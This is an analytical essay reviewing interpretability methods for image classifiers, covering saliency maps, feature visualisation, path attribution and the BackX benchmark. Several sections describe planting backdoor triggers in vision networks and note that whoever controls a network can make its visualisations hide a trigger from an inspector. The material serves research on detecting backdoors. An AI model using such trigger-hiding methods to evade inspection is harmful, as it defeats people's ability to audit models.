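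The scores between different networks, from 0.69 to 0.94, are more informative, because a pattern that exploited a quirk of VGG-16 should have little effect on ResNet-50. But some adversarial patterns also transfer between networks, and networks trained on the same photographs may share shortcuts. Akhtar and Jalwana give no scores for ordinary adversarial patterns or for older visualisation methods, so it is hard to judge how good 0.71 is. They also do not report a randomisation check on the new maps.

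### Looking for backdoors

The most practical use they propose is finding backdoors. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that makes it output a chosen class whenever an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. If nobody has an image containing the trigger, a map of one image can't reveal it, but a picture of what the model associates with the class might.

Akhtar and Jalwana trained three VGG-16 networks with backdoors. One handled clean images normally but labelled any image containing a Nike logo as a castle. The maps they made for "castle" contained visible traces of the logo, and they report discernible traces of the triggers in the compromised models generally. These examples show that the method can expose a backdoor, but the paper gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Measuring false alarms would require people to inspect maps of clean classes without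 being told which classes were clean. Akhtar and Jalwana knew both the trigger and the class to examine, whereas a real inspector might have to check all 1,000 classes. They also limit their claim to visible triggers, although some modern attacks use invisible ones.

A larger experiment suggests that the task is hard. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50. The triggers were small patches, changes to the style of the whole image, or everyday objects such as a fork. The researchers then used nine methods that synthesise or search for revealing images, and asked 1,000 people to pick the trigger from eight options, where guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked for the style triggers. The experiment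 did not test input-agnostic saliency mapping, but it did test closely related methods that visualise the output for the target class. Their success depended heavily on how they represented the image.

The same experiment supports Akhtar and Jalwana's criticism of maps of single images. Casper and colleagues tested 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a patch trigger, and most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector did.

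### How new the method is

Most of the method that Akhtar and Jalwana call the first of its kind appeared three years earlier in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2020). The earlier method follows essentially the same five steps in each round and also uses the network's activations to clean the pattern. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues had already asked what meaning a network associates with its outputs, and they had other networks classify the finished patterns, a test the model score later quantified.

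The 2020 version gives half the weight in each step to a "seed" image, which makes the results vary. It stops once the average probability of the target label reaches 0.8, and it cleans the pattern with a hard threshold instead of a gradual penalty. Its experiment was stronger in one respect, because Jalwana and colleagues left the target class out of the 256 images they drew from the ImageNet validation set. The features of a nail or a centipede therefore could not have come from photographs of one in the sample. The 2023 paper doesn't describe such a precaution.

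In the 2021 extension, Akhtar and colleagues called the results "input-agnostic visualizations". The 2023 paper cites neither of these earlier papers. Its main additions are Proposition 1, the gradual cleaning step, the model score and the backdoor study.

The underlying idea is older still. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, searched for the image $I$ that maximises

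$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $S_c$ is the score for class $c$ and the second term keeps pixel values small. They noted that the result depicts the network's notion of a class and "is not specific to any particular image". They started from a blank image and needed only the average of the training images, so their method relies on a dataset less than the 2023 one does. Akhtar and Jalwana cite this work as an early use of gradients for saliency, but do not discuss its class pictures. Akhtar, in the survey published the same year, calls input-agnostic mapping a "rare exception" among methods that explain single images. That is fair only if the older class pictures don't count as explanations.

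### What critics of feature visualisation found

Simonyan and colleagues' class pictures are a form of feature visualisation, which creates an image that strongly activates some part of a network. The most serious criticism of this approach comes from *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023), which shows that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations display almost anything. Geirhos and colleagues added a detector to Inception-V1 that distinguishes photographs from synthetic visualisations with 99.49% accuracy. When the input is a photograph, a unit for feathers responds to feathers as usual. When someone tries to visualise that unit, the detector switches to a different unit and the picture shows a doughnut. Manipulating the whole last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

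This matters for the backdoor study because whoever plants a backdoor controls the network and could try to hide the trigger from an inspector in the same way. The detector would need retraining, since Akhtar and Jalwana's method feeds the network altered photographs rather than images generated from noise.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. If a picture of a class explains how the network recognises that class, it should activate much the same units as real photographs of the class. In about the first two thirds of the layers, the activations it produced were no more similar to those from photographs of its own class than the activations from photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for input-agnostic maps, although it would test faithfulness better than the model score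 does because it includes the network's response to ordinary photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a more general theoretical result about neural networks. Knowing exactly which inputs produce a unit's highest and lowest activations can't guarantee a correct prediction of its response to a new photograph, even of whether that response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. The proof concerns the worst case, so visualisations may still be informative in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them. The castle maps fit that advice well, since an inspector who suspects a logo can paste it onto other photographs and see whether the label changes.

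Researchers continue to use and revise feature visualisation. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to features that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from a classifier. It penalises large pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Akhtar and Jalwana's version has had less influence. *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification* (2024) cites it, but independent tests of it are hard to find, as they are for CAMERAS.

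## Path attribution and the search for a reliable test

Path attribution explains single images and gives a mathematical guarantee about the attribution scores. The plain gradient can miss an important pixel once the class score has levelled off. Path methods avoid this by gradually turning a reference image, which represents the absence of the input's features, into the input. They add up the gradients along the way, including those from the stage where a feature starts to affect the class score.

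Integrated Gradients, the best-known path method, dates from 2017 and uses a black reference image and a straight path. For an input $x$, a reference $x'$ and a class score $F$, pixel $i$ receives

$$\phi_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The guarantee is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the change in output:

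$$\sum_i \phi_i(x, x') = F(x) - F(x').$$

If the network gives the photograph a "dog" score of 12 and the black image a score of 2, the pixel scores sum to 10. In practice, the sum is approximate because programs average the gradient at only 20 to 50 points on the path.

The formula also has a weakness. With a black reference, a black pixel in the photograph has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and gets no importance, even if it belongs to a black dog. A white reference would do the same to white pixels.

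### How a reference distorts the scores

A black reference can also mislead when no pixel is black. In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang and colleagues show this with a function of two features. It equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), both features are above 1, so the first has three times the effect of the second.

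Integrated Gradients, starting from (0, 0), gives different results. Two thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where the first formula applies. The average gradient for $x_1$ is $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 3 = \tfrac{5}{3}$, which gives a score of 2.5. The same calculation gives $x_2$ a score of 3.5, so the less influential feature appears more important. At (4, 4), the scores are 10 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$. Both pairs of scores satisfy completeness because they sum to the outputs, 6 and 16.

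A reference at (3, 3) restores the ratio because the whole path then lies in the region of the second formula. The scores at (4, 4) become 3 and 1, and those at (1.5, 1.5) become −4.5 and −1.5, which are negative because the output is lower there than at the reference. Yang and colleagues connect this to weak dependence on the input, the property that the input affects the scores only by determining which linear piece of the network applies. They conclude that the reference should come from the same piece as the input.

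That condition isn't quite enough. A reference at (3, 2) lies in the same piece, but it gives (4, 4) scores of 3 and 2, because the two features are at different distances from the reference. Yang and colleagues drop the factor $x - x'$ in their proof but keep it in the formula they finally use. Also, if the path never leaves one linear piece, the gradient is constant, so integration adds nothing to the plain gradient, which already has weak dependence. The scores of 10 and 6 correctly divide up the rise from 0 to 16, and mislead only as a description of how the function behaves at (4, 4).

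### References from similar images

Local Path Integration (LPI) chooses references from the training images. Yang and colleagues run the whole training set through the network and group the images by their class scores, assuming that the network treats images with similar outputs in similar ways. They divide each group into smaller clusters and keep the image nearest the centre of each. To explain a new photograph, LPI finds its group, draws 20 of these images as references and takes one random point on each path.

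The groups are very broad, with nine for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34, although the networks distinguish 1,000 classes. Most paths must cross many linear pieces, so LPI only loosely follows the theory that motivates it.

Yang and colleagues evaluated LPI on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images using insertion and deletion scores. Insertion adds pixels in order, starting with those the map ranks highest, and measures how quickly the output rises, so higher scores are better. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, so lower scores are better. In the table, Expected Gradients uses random training images as references, and Adversarial Gradient Integration uses an image altered to fool the network.

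| Method | VGG-16 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | ResNet-34 insertion | ResNet-34 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
| Gradient | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.487 | 0.175 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.489 | 0.425 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.526 | 0.259 |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.484 | 0.184 | 0.531 | 0.278 |
| LPI | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.257 |

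LPI beats the other path methods in every column, but its lead over the nearest rival is only 0.002 to 0.016. On ResNet-34, the plain gradient has a much better deletion score, and Integrated Gradients does worse than a random order. Both figures repeat numbers from elsewhere in the table, so they may be printing errors. The best evidence for local references is the comparison with Expected Gradients, which differs from LPI mainly in where its references come from. On ResNet-34, LPI does better with five references than Expected Gradients does with 20.

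Insertion and deletion have a well-known flaw. A photograph with half its pixels missing is unlike anything in the training set, so the output may change because the image is strange rather than because it has lost important evidence. The same paper introduces DiffID to reduce this problem. It compares an image that keeps only the most important pixels with one that keeps the same number of the least important. If the first preserves 60% of the original output and the second 10%, the difference is 0.5. Both images are strange, so that effect should partly cancel. The printed definition, read literally, compares an image with itself, but the comparison described above is clearly the intended one.

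### A reference with the same output

In their 2023 ICML paper on path attribution, Akhtar and Jalwana construct a reference image instead of choosing one. They look for an image whose pixels are very different from the input's but whose logits, the network's class scores before conversion into probabilities, are almost the same. They also discard gradients along the path that conflict with the game-theoretic idea behind path attribution, in which each feature goes from absent to present. They report a consistent gain over the baseline methods on several datasets, models and metrics.

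Completeness makes attributions hard to interpret when the reference has nearly the same output as the image. If the image has a "dog" score of 12 and the reference has 11.9, a complete set of attributions sums to 0.1, so large positive scores have to cancel against large negative ones. In the earlier example, (3, 7) lies in the same linear piece as (4, 4) and also gives an output of 16, so using it as the reference gives the two features scores of 3 and −3. Any other reference in that piece with an output of 16 also gives equal and opposite scores, so none can recover the ratio of 3 to 1. The ranking of the pixels may still be informative in a real network, but the scores no longer show how much each pixel contributed to the 12. It is also hard to see how a reference can represent the absence of the features a network relies on if the network scores it almost exactly like the original image.

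Discarding gradients can also break completeness, because the attributions add up to the change in output only if every point on the path counts. In the recalibration paper, Yang, Akhtar and their co-authors use a related method that keeps only the points where a pixel's gradient has the same sign as its remaining distance to the input. This improved the scores of five existing path methods. But every contribution it keeps is positive, so attributions of 3 and −3 would become 3 and 0, and their sum would no longer match the change in output. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the modification "carries the risk of violating the completeness axiom".

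Insertion and deletion cannot detect such a violation because they use only the order of the pixels. Akhtar writes in the 2023 survey that maps from existing path methods seldom strictly have the properties claimed for them. Akhtar attributes part of the problem to the ideas' origin in game theory, where a player's absence has a clear meaning, whereas nobody has a good definition of an absent pixel.

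*UNI* (2024), a later attempt to find better references, describes the problem as "largely unsolved". It cites Akhtar and Jalwana for the observation that the best reference varies with the task, the model and the image.

### What completeness can guarantee

Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Soft Local Completeness* that completeness over the whole image, where attributions add up to the correct total, does not ensure a faithful map. They propose encouraging completeness within smaller regions as well.

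*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives a more general result. It covers methods, such as Integrated Gradients, that are both complete and linear. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. For moderately rich classes of models, a condition neural networks easily meet, such methods can provably do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves.

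A function of a single feature illustrates this. If the output is 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, completeness requires the feature's score to be 1, whether the function is rising or falling steeply at the input. A user therefore can't learn from the score what would happen if the feature increased slightly. The theorem means that completeness can't replace a test of what a map reveals, though it doesn't show that every map from a trained network is useless. It also makes the possible loss of completeness in the ICML method less serious, provided that other evidence shows the maps to be faithful.

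### Metrics that arrive with new methods

Such evidence is hard to get. Akhtar's survey describes model fidelity as the most essential property of an explanation but finds no agreed way to measure it. The survey gives insertion and deletion tests its highest rating for fidelity and the pointing game no credit, though it also notes that removing pixels can produce images unlike those the network was trained on. One remedy is to retrain the network on images with pixels removed, but this tests the map on a different network from the one it explains.

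The survey also criticises the common habit of adding a minor new metric to a paper about a new method, and calls for work devoted entirely to evaluation. Akhtar's own papers are open to the same criticism. CAMERAS introduced two map-density scores, the input-agnostic mapping paper introduced the model score, and the LPI paper introduced DiffID. Each method did well on its own new metric. The metrics aren't necessarily wrong, but researchers who design both a method and its metric can easily favour the same qualities in each.

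The survey ends its list of challenges with a call for techniques that provide ground truth, a known right answer. Researchers had already begun to build such tests. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) controls the data so that only certain features carry information about the label. A network that performs well must then be using those features, so a good map should highlight them.

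### BackX and its planted answer

BackX has the same aim but uses a backdoor, and its paper proposes no new attribution method. Yang and colleagues begin with four criteria for a benchmark. It should leave the model unchanged, use images like those the model was trained on, have a correct answer to compare with, and use a score that responds to changes in the map. Deletion and insertion fail the second criterion. They think DiffID, which three of the paper's four authors had helped to propose, fails it too. They give BackX 3.5 points out of 4, the highest total in their comparison.

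The test has four steps:

1. Add a trigger to some of the training images, typically a tenth of them, and change their labels to a chosen target class. Train the network on the result.
2. Add the trigger to a test image and make a map for the target class.
3. Replace the pixels the map ranks highest with the same pixels from the clean image.
4. Classify the repaired image and see whether the backdoor still works.

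The backdoors barely affected accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet, it fell from 72.4% to 71.7% with a half-transparent trigger, which produced the target label 99.8% of the time. A map that finds the trigger should therefore undo the attack after only a few replacements. BackX records how often the attack still succeeds and the trigger recall, which is the share of the trigger's pixels that the map found. Another score requires the output for the target class to fall and the output for the true class to recover, so that a map can't do well merely by disrupting the attack.

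This resembles the repair test in the CAMERAS supplement but avoids its circularity, because the trigger's position doesn't depend on any attribution method. The repaired image also differs from a normal photograph only in what remains of the trigger, so it is much less strange than an image with half its pixels missing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a small shift remains.

They tested nine methods in three groups:

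- **Based on class activation maps (CAM):** Grad-CAM and FullGrad, which also takes account of the constant terms in the network's layers.
- **Gradient-based:** the plain gradient, Guided Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.
- **Path-based:** Integrated Gradients, a version with random-noise references, Adversarial Gradient Integration and LPI.

The CAM-based methods generally did worse than the other two groups. Gradient-based methods did best on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, while path methods did best on German traffic signs and were more consistent across datasets. With invisible triggers, the gap between the CAM-based methods and the others narrowed. Yang and colleagues left ImageNet out of the invisible-trigger tests because even random maps could undo the attack there. Surprisingly, making a trigger more visible did not make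 it easier to locate with the maps.

The nine methods tested did not include CAMERAS or the ICML method. Grad-CAM was at a disadvantage partly because its coarse grid cannot pick out individual trigger pixels. CAMERAS is also in the CAM family but has a finer grid, which is a reason to test it on the benchmark. The LPI results are also less direct evidence about that method than they seem, because Yang and colleagues appear to have drawn its references from a single cluster of training images, which removes the local grouping that distinguishes LPI from Expected Gradients.

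The choice of settings also complicates the ranking. Yang and colleagues found that results depend on whether a method explains logits or probabilities, and on whether negative scores keep their sign. They used BackX both to choose the settings for each group of methods and to compare the groups. For path methods, they specify logits in the main text but probabilities in the appendix.

### How well known is the answer?

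A planted trigger shows where the decisive pattern is, but not which of its pixels the network uses. If a network recognises a logo from one corner, a faithful map would mark only that corner and have low trigger recall, while a less faithful map that covered the whole logo would score higher. The attack success rate is less prone to this problem, because replacing that corner would be enough to stop the attack.

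A trigger is also unusually simple evidence, since it has the same effect on almost every image. A method that finds the trigger may do worse when a network combines weak clues from across a photograph. Yang and colleagues say that backdoored networks can differ from ordinary ones in their hidden layers, but they leave the effect on the benchmark to future work.

They object to the 2018 randomisation check because it changes the model under test, which violates their first criterion. But the check only tests whether a map depends on what the network has learned, and the only way to find out is to change the network. Changing it would be a serious fault if the check measured how accurately a map explains the trained network. BackX also uses a network that its designers have altered, although it keeps that network fixed during the comparison.

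The two tests can disagree. Guided Grad-CAM did much better than Grad-CAM on BackX, but it failed the randomisation check, which Grad-CAM passed. The conflict may be less direct than this suggests, because Yang and colleagues describe a version guided by the plain gradient, while the version that failed used Guided Backpropagation. Running the randomisation check on the exact version in BackX would show whether the two tests disagree about it.
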